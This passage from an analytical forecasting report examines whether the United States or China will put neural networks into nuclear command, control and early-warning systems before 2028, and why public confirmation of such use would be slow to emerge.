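| OpenAI and Anthropic at the weapons laboratories | Yes | No | No | Research and testing | Fails: outside NC3 |
| NC3 Innovation Alliance | No product yet | Linked to it | None named | No | Fails unless it leads to a fielded network |

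## China: plans, limits and public evidence

American commanders talk about AI without naming a nuclear system that uses it, while Chinese commanders say little in public about AI or nuclear systems. Outsiders' information about China comes from American intelligence estimates, satellite photographs, official policy texts and a large technical literature by engineers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. These sources describe a new warning system in which a neural network would be useful, and engineers who know how to build one, but they don't identify a network that the system depends on.

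### Command from Beijing

The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body through which Xi Jinping runs the armed forces, has authority over China's nuclear weapons. The Rocket Force operates the land-based missiles, both nuclear and conventional. According to a study for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, cited in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint headquarters that direct conventional campaigns. The main command centre is in Beijing, with other command posts underground, on vehicles and in aircraft.

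China's short chain of command could speed up adoption, because the Central Military Commission can impose a new system on every service, which STRATCOM's commander cannot do. It also puts any neural network that filters warnings close to Xi, who would have to trust it. In April 2024 the PLA dissolved its Strategic Support Force and put a new Information Support Force in charge of its communications networks, which probably include links that carry nuclear orders.

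### American figures and Chinese texts

In the latest American estimates, published in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) puts China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 620. They can't reproduce the department's figure from the missiles they can see unless they assign up to 160 warheads to China's new silos.

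Three silo fields in the north account for much of the recent growth. The US Department of War thinks the PLA has probably loaded more than 100 of these silos with solid-fuel missiles. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports a higher SIPRI estimate of hundreds by January 2026. Admiral Correll of STRATCOM said the number of silos for DF-31 missiles was rising to 320, with up to 50 more for the older DF-5, according to The Washington Times (2026). At sea, China is refitting its missile submarines with the longer-range JL-3. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile, probably the older JL-2, more than 7,200 km into the Pacific, in the first test of that missile's full range.

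American projections of the Chinese arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but it did not. In 2020 the Pentagon expected a stockpile in the low 200s to double within a decade, but by its own count it roughly tripled in four years.

Chinese official texts give no numbers. In two white papers in 2025, the government repeated that China will not use nuclear weapons first and keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security". Chinese officials call the Pentagon's claims exaggerated, but according to Kristensen and colleagues the government has neither denied building the silo fields nor said much about them. The November white paper says China is building capabilities for strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. The two governments therefore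 agree that China wants to detect an attack early and react fast. In the nuclear section of its report, the US Department of War does not say that the Chinese satellites, radars or silos it describes use AI, although elsewhere it judges that the PLA is almost certainly adding AI to its wargaming.

### Launching on warning

China's traditional plan was to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with whatever survived, so it had little need to launch quickly. The US Department of War thinks China is now working towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which the PLA would detect incoming missiles and launch its own before they land. Such a counterstrike would require firing missiles in quick succession, as the PLA did with several intercontinental missiles from a training centre in December 2024.

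China's infrared warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars, which can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away, can probably then corroborate the alert.

If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the satellite alert leaves leaders about 26 minutes to respond. A radar that first detects the warhead 4,000 km away, when it is travelling at about 7 km per second, leaves about 10. Leaders who wait for the radar therefore have about 16 fewer minutes to decide, send an order and launch.

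Faster software can recover little of that time. Only about two minutes pass between the satellite's first detection and the alert, and software cannot make a warhead visible to radar any sooner. A neural network could save far more time if it made the infrared picture convincing enough for leaders to act without waiting for the radar. This use is more dangerous than speeding up the alert, and it is closer to the de-noising listed in the 2022 question.

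Speed matters only for missiles that are ready to fire. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers, and they doubt that Xi would normally hand them to the military after removing so many of its leaders. SIPRI thinks China may have begun to keep some warheads on high alert occasionally. But the PLA would want a reliable warning system before it put many warheads on alert, so its engineers have reason to improve the filters now.

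Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that China probably has no firm two-sensor rule. They note that a 2020 PLA textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. A research director in the Rocket Force was also praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Chinese engineers want to fuse data from several sensors into one assessment, which would make it harder to tell what each sensor detected.

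This evidence is suggestive but thin, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that it is hard to be confident about such a sensitive system. Journals are unlikely to describe a secret procedure, and the American rule doesn't appear by name in unclassified government documents either.

Whether China has such a rule also affects the 2022 question. A neural network that fuses sensor data is essential if commanders act on its output alone, but a judge could reasonably decide that it is not if they treat the output as advice alongside separate satellite and radar assessments.

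### Papers, tenders and chips

Some of the Chinese papers that Richter and Tom collect involve neural networks. In 2017 Li Changxi and colleagues proposed recognising ballistic missiles by combining data across sensors and over time in an "FNN model", which can mean a feedforward or a fuzzy neural network. Lin Han and colleagues published a related method in 2018. The authors have PLA affiliations, so Chinese military engineers were working on such methods about five years before IST and Metaculus asked their question.

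Other papers address the same problem but don't necessarily use a neural network. Xue Guibin and colleagues, from units linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, designed a system to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared warning satellites and reviewed ways to suppress them. Another team reduced false alarms by combining several scans of the area where a target should appear next, a method that classical software can also carry out.

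A paper is evidence that researchers were interested in a method and could make it work, at least in a test. It is weak evidence that the military will field it, because engineers also publish on things that no army ever buys. Suppose the initial estimate is a 20% chance that the PLA will field a neural network for nuclear warning before 2028. The chance that papers on the subject exist is, say, 95% if the PLA will field one and 90% if it won't. Finding such papers then raises the estimate only to about 21%. The same reasoning applies to the Chinese studies of glide paths and anti-jamming.

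A tender, a public notice inviting suppliers to bid, would be stronger evidence because fewer ideas get that far. If such a notice would come to light in 30% of cases where fielding follows and 10% of cases where it doesn't, finding one would raise the same 20% to about 43%. But it would show only an intention to buy. The supplier might never deliver, and a notice for "intelligent target recognition" might not specify whether the radar serves nuclear warning or ordinary air defence.

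The procurement news of November 2026 was about chips, not nuclear software. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that a US commission found the PLA seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. Those chips are very important for training large language models, but a network that filters a radar signal can be tiny. The 45 networks in the aircraft collision-avoidance system took up less than 3 MB in total. An order for advanced chips is therefore weak evidence of a network in nuclear command, and a shortage of them would do little to prevent one.

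### The forecasters' two reasons

The forecasters thought China more likely to integrate a network partly because its government treats AI as a strategic priority, which it still does. AI is central to the latest five-year plan, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), and Xi chaired a meeting on the military uses of AI in July 2026. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports.

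None of this concerns nuclear command. Saalman notes that China's 2017 national AI plan mentions nuclear matters only when discussing the security of nuclear power. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, find that official Chinese policy does not address putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, though Chinese experts debate it. AI is a priority in both China and the United States, so that gives little reason to expect the two countries to differ.

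Chinese researchers seem to worry that the United States will be first to use AI in nuclear operations. In November 2026 Chris Buckley of the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found widespread concern that American AI could help find and destroy China's missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut the time it needs for nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. World Journal's *紐時：美AI強權恐衝擊中核武戰略 解放軍核彈頭危險了*, a Chinese-language summary of the review, adds that Chinese experts fear falling behind in applying AI and that the Rocket Force is closely watching STRATCOM.

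The 90-second figure is hypothetical, and nothing STRATCOM has announced comes near it. The fear is evidence about Chinese motives, but it could lead China to copy what it thinks the Americans are building, or to protect its missiles without putting any AI into its own command system. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, which Saalman summarises, suggested hardening silos, attacking the enemy's sensors and deceiving its networks. So far China's visible response has been to build silos and spread out its forces. Other Chinese studies examine how AI could help the Rocket Force's missiles get past defences, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Much of that would happen aboard the missile, outside nuclear command.

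The second reason, that China has fewer legacy systems, is stronger. The United States has to replace or retrofit old warning software, while China is still building its system. In 2024 and early 2025, China launched two more satellites that probably carry infrared sensors. A Chinese contractor could have put a neural network into the first version of the software without persuading anyone to give up a filter they already trusted.

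But because China's system is new, its satellites have had fewer years to record fires, reflections and launches, and its engineers have no filter with decades of service to compare a network against. If they had recorded 300 real launches and a network had caught all of them, then by the 3/n rule they could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than one in 100. Mennesson and Harjani add that secrecy limits the gathering and sharing of data within nuclear command, so a network may receive inputs that its engineers never prepared it for. Although having fewer legacy systems probably makes a network easier to install in China, it probably also makes the network harder to trust.

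### Distrust of officers and of machines

Xi's anticorruption campaign has removed two Rocket Force commanders, some of their deputies and a top engineer, all of whom worked on nuclear weapons. In 2023 officers from the navy and air force took over senior posts in the Rocket Force. The US Department of War thinks the wider purge has lowered leaders' confidence in the PLA's commanders.

The purge probably slows adoption, although a leader who distrusts his officers might like software that sends him information directly and can't take bribes. The corruption extends to the companies that would supply the software, and the Department connects corrupt procurement to malfunctioning lids on missile silos. In March 2024 He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, complained about poor equipment and false reports to the commission's leaders, and a year later the authorities reportedly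 detained him as well. A supplier's faked test results for a neural network would be much harder for an inspector to notice than a silo lid that doesn't open.

Chinese writers also have technical doubts. In 2021 an expert in the *PLA Daily* used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that two military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in internet governance whom Saalman cites, worries that leaders in an emergency would doubt a nuclear control system if they couldn't see how it worked.

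These are mostly objections to relying on AI for decisions, and they apply much less to a filter whose output officers assess. The technical literature is more favorable to filters. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, cited by Richter and Tom, found that the writers worried mainly about false negatives, such as missing a real attack, an emphasis American analysts did not share. Engineers who worry most about missing an attack have a reason to want a more sensitive detector, which a neural network offers.

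### The Lima statement and later talks

In May 2024 Paul Dean of the US State Department publicly asked China to promise, as the United States had, that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reports that Beijing had already declined to follow up on the arms control talks of November 2023. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

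Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that this is only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, and that he wouldn't call it an agreement. It is not legally binding, doesn't define human control and has no way to check compliance. It also omits the actions "informing and executing" the decision, which American policy covers.

Rose Gottemoeller, a former US under secretary of state, told the Senate in December 2025 that the presidents had agreed on a person in the loop for "nuclear command and control decision making", according to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025). Her description is broader than what they affirmed, though she added that diplomats still had to work out what the agreement meant. The presidents' statement, as written, is compatible with a neural network in any of the eight functions.

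In its November 2025 white paper, China called for human control over "all relevant weapons systems", without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman sees this as a return to the broader wording of 2021. This wording covers more weapons but leaves China to decide which are relevant.

After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the Chinese account of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. None of this includes enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi, President Trump and President Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military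 decisions that use AI, Clubic reports.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation may be easier on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear issues. In September, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control". This might be the most useful next step, because it would keep the two countries from using the same words to justify different degrees of automation. If the definition also covered the data that inform a decision, it could restrict a learned warning filter. Neither government has endorsed the proposal, and talks on AI in nuclear systems are very unlikely to change what the PLA installs before 2028.

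### The Chinese leads against the criteria

None of the public leads meets all the criteria. As in the American case, "unknown" means that no public source settles the point.

| Lead | Neural network? | Part of NC3? | Function on the list? | In use and essential? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared warning satellites and large radars | Unknown | Yes | De-noising | In use | Not shown: no network documented |
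| AI that Saalman lists in radars and early-warning platforms | Unknown; "AI" | Possibly | Possibly de-noising | Unknown | Not shown: method and nuclear role unclear |
| Missile-recognition papers of 2017 and 2018 | Yes | No evidence | De-noising, on a broad reading | No evidence | Not shown: research only |
| Recognition system from the Xinjiang test complex units | Unknown | No evidence | De-noising, on a broad reading | Design only | Not shown |
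| Rocket Force university's glide-path network | Yes | No evidence | Trajectory planning | Simulation only | Not shown: research only |
| AI for getting missiles past defences | Unknown | Mostly outside | Mostly not | Research | Fails unless planners at headquarters use it |
| AI in PLA wargaming | Unknown | Unclear | Excluded | In development | Fails: excluded by the criteria |
| Nvidia chips | Not a network | No evidence | No | Sought by the PLA | Not evidence of integration |

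Saalman makes the most direct published claim of integration, drawing on technical, media and industry reports to describe AI for decision-making and situational awareness in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms. But "AI" in such reports can mean software with written rules, and many radars and warning aircraft serve air defence rather than nuclear warning. The infrared satellites and large radars are a more promising lead because their nuclear role is clearer and they perform a listed function. They are in much the same position as FORGE in the United States, except that they are already in service, while FORGE was not due to support the American national missile watch until early 2027.

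## Why public confirmation is hard to obtain

Nobody outside the programmes can tell whether FORGE or China's infrared warning satellites, the closest US and Chinese leads, use a neural network. Secrecy is part of the reason, but much of this information would not be public even if neither government were trying to hide it.

### What an outsider can observe

Analysts can count China's missile silos in satellite photographs, and can do much the same with radars and submarines, but the photographs don't show what software a system runs. If an engineer replaces a radar's old filter with a neural network, the antenna looks the same and sends the same pulses. Only the people who work with the radar's output could notice a difference, and they may not know what kind of program produced it.

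Foreign intelligence can track a full-scale test of a command system without learning how the system works. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing remarkable. Blair (1993), a former American launch officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system involved. He reported in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the Soviet general staff was rehearsing a way to order a nuclear counterattack after an enemy strike had killed the country's leaders. By his account, the first missile carried a radio transmitter, launched automatically and relayed a firing order to the second, a step the Americans had missed. Other writers call this system Perimeter, or Dead Hand.

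Compliance with arms control agreements on AI would also be hard to verify. Treaty inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and no comparable measurements exist for AI, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The European Leadership Network (2025) notes that even if every nuclear state promised that humans would have the final say, there would be "no simple way to verify this".

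*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews Baker's argument that governments could verify limits on AI about as well as they have verified nuclear limits if they focused on hardware such as chips. That might work for the largest models, but a warning filter is too small to need special chips.

### Secrecy, small parts and loose wording

Classification is the most obvious obstacle. An enemy who knew how warning software worked would find it easier to evade, so the people who know the details aren't allowed to discuss them. According to the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations (SHAFR), the US declassification mandate covers records more than 25 years old. A record from the end of 2027 will reach that age in 2052, almost 15 years after the cut-off for the 2022 question. Even then, its release isn't guaranteed. In the State Department's published version of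 the *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a set of Eisenhower-era instructions on nuclear use from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the words "text not declassified" replace the whole section on operational limitations.

Small changes can stay unknown without anyone hiding them. Wehsener and colleagues report that the forecasters thought the public would be more likely to learn of a large integration than of one inside a subcomponent. A new filter might be one of hundreds of changes in a software release. When the Space Force accepted FORGE's data processing, it announced better speed and accuracy, which could have come from a neural network or from faster computers.

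Contractors have commercial reasons to be vague. A company that sells warning software benefits from advertising "machine learning", but explaining how its product works would help its rivals. A November 2026 opinion piece on the news site Common Dreams lists the companies that hold the government's major AI contracts and the sums, including awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its complaint that the contracts remain national security secrets is therefore too strong. The public lacks the technical details, and the 2022 question depends on them.

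*Loose use of the term "AI"* makes many official and expert statements hard to use as evidence about neural networks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes the US as applying AI to "some components" of NC3, but doesn't name the function or the kind of model. The War Zone found officers discussing AI for tasks ranging from delivering orders to managing maintenance. Mennesson and Harjani write that in NC3 the term generally means systems trained on data, but the Federation's 2025 workshop report also counted rule-based programs.

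*Systems shared with conventional forces* may be only partly disclosed. General Cotton said in 2024 that AI could help to integrate nuclear and conventional operations, and Hays writes that NC3 modernisation has to align with the Pentagon's wider effort to connect all the services' sensors and forces. The military talks more freely about conventional systems, so the public may well learn that a satellite terminal or radar contains a neural network. But the 2022 question also requires a nuclear function to run through that network, and the military is least likely to disclose whether one does.

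### Reasons to reveal and reasons to conceal

Governments do have reasons to disclose information about these systems. Commanders have to tell Congress what the money they request is for, and military services have to describe what they want to buy to find suppliers. Officials may also want to reassure the public and rival states that humans remain in control, or to convince an enemy that a surprise attack would fail.

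None of these reasons for disclosure requires much detail. Congress can read the specifics in a classified annex. Reassurance concerns the launch decision, and filters don't make that decision. For deterrence, a government only has to claim that its warning system works. Naming the method could weaken that claim by prompting the enemy to look for decoys that fool the system.

Officials also have reason to stay silent because an announcement could alarm the public. The Common Dreams piece describes a scenario in which rival nuclear AI systems communicate secretly and override safeguards. A network that removed cloud glare from infrared images could not do either, but an official who announced it would still have to answer the accusation that the military had put AI in charge of nuclear war.

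Governments can also have reason to conceal nuclear arrangements from their allies. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. At a meeting in June 1958, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American nuclear use or expel American forces. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Burr (2001) describes these events in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

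Mennesson and Harjani ask whether both governments' silence on AI in nuclear command comes from inattention or deliberate ambiguity. The answer matters for the forecast because inattentive officials might accidentally reveal any use of neural networks, while officials who value ambiguity would work to keep it secret.

### Experiments on automated launch threats

The best evidence that a country might want to reveal its use of AI comes from a different and far more dangerous use. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether a country could make a nuclear threat more convincing by announcing that a computer would carry it out. A threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out invites destruction in return, but a leader who hands the decision to a machine can no longer back down so easily. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a driver in a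 game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. The tactic works only if the adversary knows about it, so the leader has to reveal the machine.

In one survey experiment, British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO used them anyway, and said whether they would support using them. They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. In one form of this threat, Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one of the two forms, while members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

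The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| Respondents | Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 points higher | 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
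| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 39.1% against 38.5%, no significant difference | About 9 points fewer supported defying it | 28.2% against 26.3%, no significant difference |

The second public study used milder wording. It left out, for example, a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision.

Making the threat explicit seems to matter more than automating it. In the first study, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat of either kind. Automation didn't make the threat more believable to the MPs, whose answers are the best guide to how a government would react. They were somewhat less willing to defy the automated threat, perhaps because they were less sure of their estimates. But the sample was small, and answering a survey is very different from deciding in a crisis.

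The scenario also avoided the problem of verification by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was switched on. A real leader would have to convince the target that it was on, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt could weaken the threat.

The motive hardly applies to the eight functions on the 2022 list. Schwartz and Horowitz studied automated launch and left early warning and targeting to future research. A neural network that filters noise out of radar data doesn't stop a leader from backing down, so announcing it would give no bargaining advantage. But the public's greater fear of accidents might carry over, because many people would take "AI in nuclear warning" to mean something close to automated launch. If so, the experiments are better evidence that a state would conceal such a network than that it would announce it.

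History also counts against the motive, because the Soviet Union built something close to the machine this theory describes and then kept quiet about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in *Dr. Strangelove* about the mistake of keeping such a machine secret.

### How long earlier facts took to surface

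Blair's article about Perimeter appeared in the New York Times on 8 October 1993, almost nine years after the exercise, but it did not amount to confirmation. The Independent reported that specialists consulted by the New York Times thought his account unlikely but not impossible. In 2009 the journalist Nicholas Thompson wrote in Wired that the Russians still wouldn't discuss the system, and that former senior officials at the White House and State Department had never heard of it. Infowarrior's *Soviet Doomsday Machine* reproduces the article.

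Suppose forecasters in the early 1980s had faced a question like the 2022 one, asking whether the Soviet Union would automate part of its launch system before 1985, with ten more years for the news to come out. Blair's article would have appeared about 15 months before the deadline, but the question would still have been hard to judge. The exercise took place in November 1984, while IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* says the system came online in 1985, so the answer would depend on which event counted. Four decades after the exercise, public accounts also still differ on how automatic the system was. Blair described a small team that performed mechanical procedures while the machine did the rest. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the machine would pass launch authority to an official in a bunker, who could presumably have refused to use it.

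Eisenhower's advance delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons took far longer to become public. He approved guidelines for it on 22 May 1957 and instructions to commanders in late 1959. The earliest published mention may be a spring 1983 journal article by the historian David Rosenberg, about 26 years after the guidelines. The National Security Archive published the first documents in March 1998, nearly 41 years after the guidelines, in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Even then the White House would not comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

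A government appeals panel declassified the instructions on 4 April 2001, after the Archive first requested them in 1993. Part of the text stayed secret, apparently because the Defense Department's representative objected that it related to war plans still in effect. If a neural network entered American service in December 2027 and took as long to be mentioned publicly as advance delegation did, the first mention would come around 2053.

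The replacement of some floppy disks became public much faster. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which can carry a president's launch order to missile silos, stored data on 8-inch disks. The television programme 60 Minutes made the disks famous in 2014 (Insinna, *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*). The Air Force replaced them in June 2019, and Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi told the trade publication C4ISRNET four months later, on 17 October.

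The disks are the closest parallel to a neural filter because they were a small part of a large nuclear system, and it is encouraging that their replacement became public. But reporters already knew about the disks and had a reason to ask what had happened to them, and the change was good news for the Air Force. Rossi described the replacement only as a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution". An equally vague phrase about signal processing would leave the 2022 question open.

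Press accounts of such details can also be wrong. Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* says the department had used the disks for more than 50 years, but IBM didn't start selling floppy disks until 1971, 48 years before the department replaced them.

These cases probably make disclosure look faster than it usually is, because all three facts eventually came out and nobody can measure the delay for facts that are still secret.

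### A question that settled within a year

Some questions about nuclear command are much easier to settle. On 11 November 2021, Metaculus asked whether the next Nuclear Posture Review would explicitly affirm that only humans may decide to authorise nuclear use, and 41 forecasters put the chance at 78% (*By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions*, 2021). The Pentagon published the review on 27 October 2022 and promised in one sentence to keep a human "in the loop" (U.S. Department of Defense, *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, 2022). That sentence was enough for Metaculus to settle the question as a yes the same day.

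Congress received the classified version of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review in March 2022, but the public version came out only seven months later. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* attributes the delay mainly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

A similar Metaculus question, *By 2024, will Russia clearly and publicly affirm that decisions to authorize*, resolved no. That question was about whether Russia would make a public statement, so silence was enough to resolve it correctly. Silence will also produce a no on the 2022 question, but it could mean either that no network exists or that nobody has disclosed it.

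### Integration and disclosure

The chance of a yes is the chance that a country integrates a neural network, multiplied by the chance that the public finds out if it does. Wehsener and colleagues report one forecaster's estimates of both. For the United States, a 60% chance of integration and a 35% chance of disclosure give 21%. For China, 70% and 15% give 10.5%, half the US figure despite the higher chance of integration.

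If nothing has come out by 2038, the probability that a country integrated a network is

I × (1 − D) / (1 − I × D)

where I is the chance of integration and D is the chance of disclosure if it happens. For the United States, that is 0.6 × 0.65 / 0.79, or about 49%. For China, it is 0.7 × 0.85 / 0.895, or about 66%. After more than 15 years of silence, the forecaster should still think it about even odds that the United States had a network before 2028, and about two to one that China did. On these figures, the chance that Metaculus records a no despite a working network is 39% for the United States and nearly 60% for China.

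The published medians, 20% for the United States and 15% for China, aren't split this way, and the split makes a large difference. Every combination in this table gives a 20% chance of a yes.

| Chance of integration | Chance of disclosure if integrated | Chance of a yes | Chance of integration after silence to 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 75% |

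A reader who knows only the 20% therefore can't tell whether silence should be reassuring.

The lack of public confirmation by December 2026 is even weaker evidence, because the forecaster's chances of disclosure cover the period to 2038. Suppose an American network would have had only a 5% chance of being disclosed by now, and a Chinese one 2%. The forecaster's 60% estimate for the US then falls to about 59%, and the 70% estimate for China falls by less than half a point. A missed deadline in a programme such as FORGE would be a better reason to lower an estimate than the lack of an announcement.

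Silence is also stronger evidence against a large integration than a small one. Suppose the 60% chance for the United States consists of a 20% chance of something large, such as a new planning system, and a 40% chance of only a small filter. Suppose also that the large one has a 65% chance of becoming public and the small one 20%, which gives a weighted average equal to the forecaster's 35%. If nothing has become public by 2038, the chance of the large integration falls from 20% to about 9%, while the chance of the small one stays at about 40%.

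The forecaster's 35% for the United States seems reasonable, if slightly high. A judge has to establish that the program is a neural network, that it is part of NC3, that it performs a listed function and that the function depended on it before 2028. If each of these facts independently had a 75% chance of becoming public, there would be only a 32% chance that all four did. One document could contain several of them, which raises the chance, but the last is much harder to learn than the others.

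The formula also assumes that nobody mistakenly reports a qualifying network. If loose reporting about "AI" had a 5% chance of producing a false yes when the United States had no such network, the chance of a yes would rise from 21% to 23%, and about one yes in eleven would be wrong.

### Documents that could confirm a network

An official who wanted to settle the American half of the question could do it in one sentence. Without that, these are the most likely sources:

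- A public audit. GAO's *Information Technology* (2016), by the audit agency of Congress, is the best model. One row of a table gave the floppy-disk system's name, its purpose, its 1970s IBM computer and its disks. A similar row on missile warning software could establish most of what a judge needs.
- A report from the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose testers might have to explain what kind of software they tested.
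- Budget documents. They are good evidence that a programme exists and has a nuclear purpose, but they pay for development as well as use, and usually say "machine learning" at most.
- Contract notices, patents and engineers' papers. They are the most likely to name the type of network and the least likely to show that crews rely on it.
- Testimony to Congress. A senator could ask STRATCOM's commander directly whether any nuclear warning software contains a neural network, though the commander could ask to answer in a closed session.
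- The independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack-warning systems that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to commission. It covers the right systems, but a public version might leave out the software.
- An inquiry into a false alarm. Investigators would have to explain which program made the mistake, so this could be the most detailed account of all.
- Interviews with people who designed or operated the system, which is how Blair put together his account of Perimeter.

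For China, public confirmation may be most likely to come from the US government. American intelligence agencies might learn of a Chinese neural network in ways that journalists can't, and the Pentagon could publish the finding in its annual report on China's armed forces. It would have an incentive to disclose a Chinese system but not one of its own. A judge should ask what the network does and treat the claim carefully, because past American projections of Chinese nuclear forces have been both too high and too low. A Chinese award notice, or an article in a military newspaper praising a unit for its new software, would be harder to dismiss.

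A document confirming the use of a neural network would also have to show when the network was introduced. GAO listed the floppy-disk system as 53 years old, though its computer dated from the 1970s, and noted that a system's components could be newer than its listed age. An audit published in 2031 could likewise confirm that American missile warning relied on a neural network without showing whether the network was in place before 1 January 2028.
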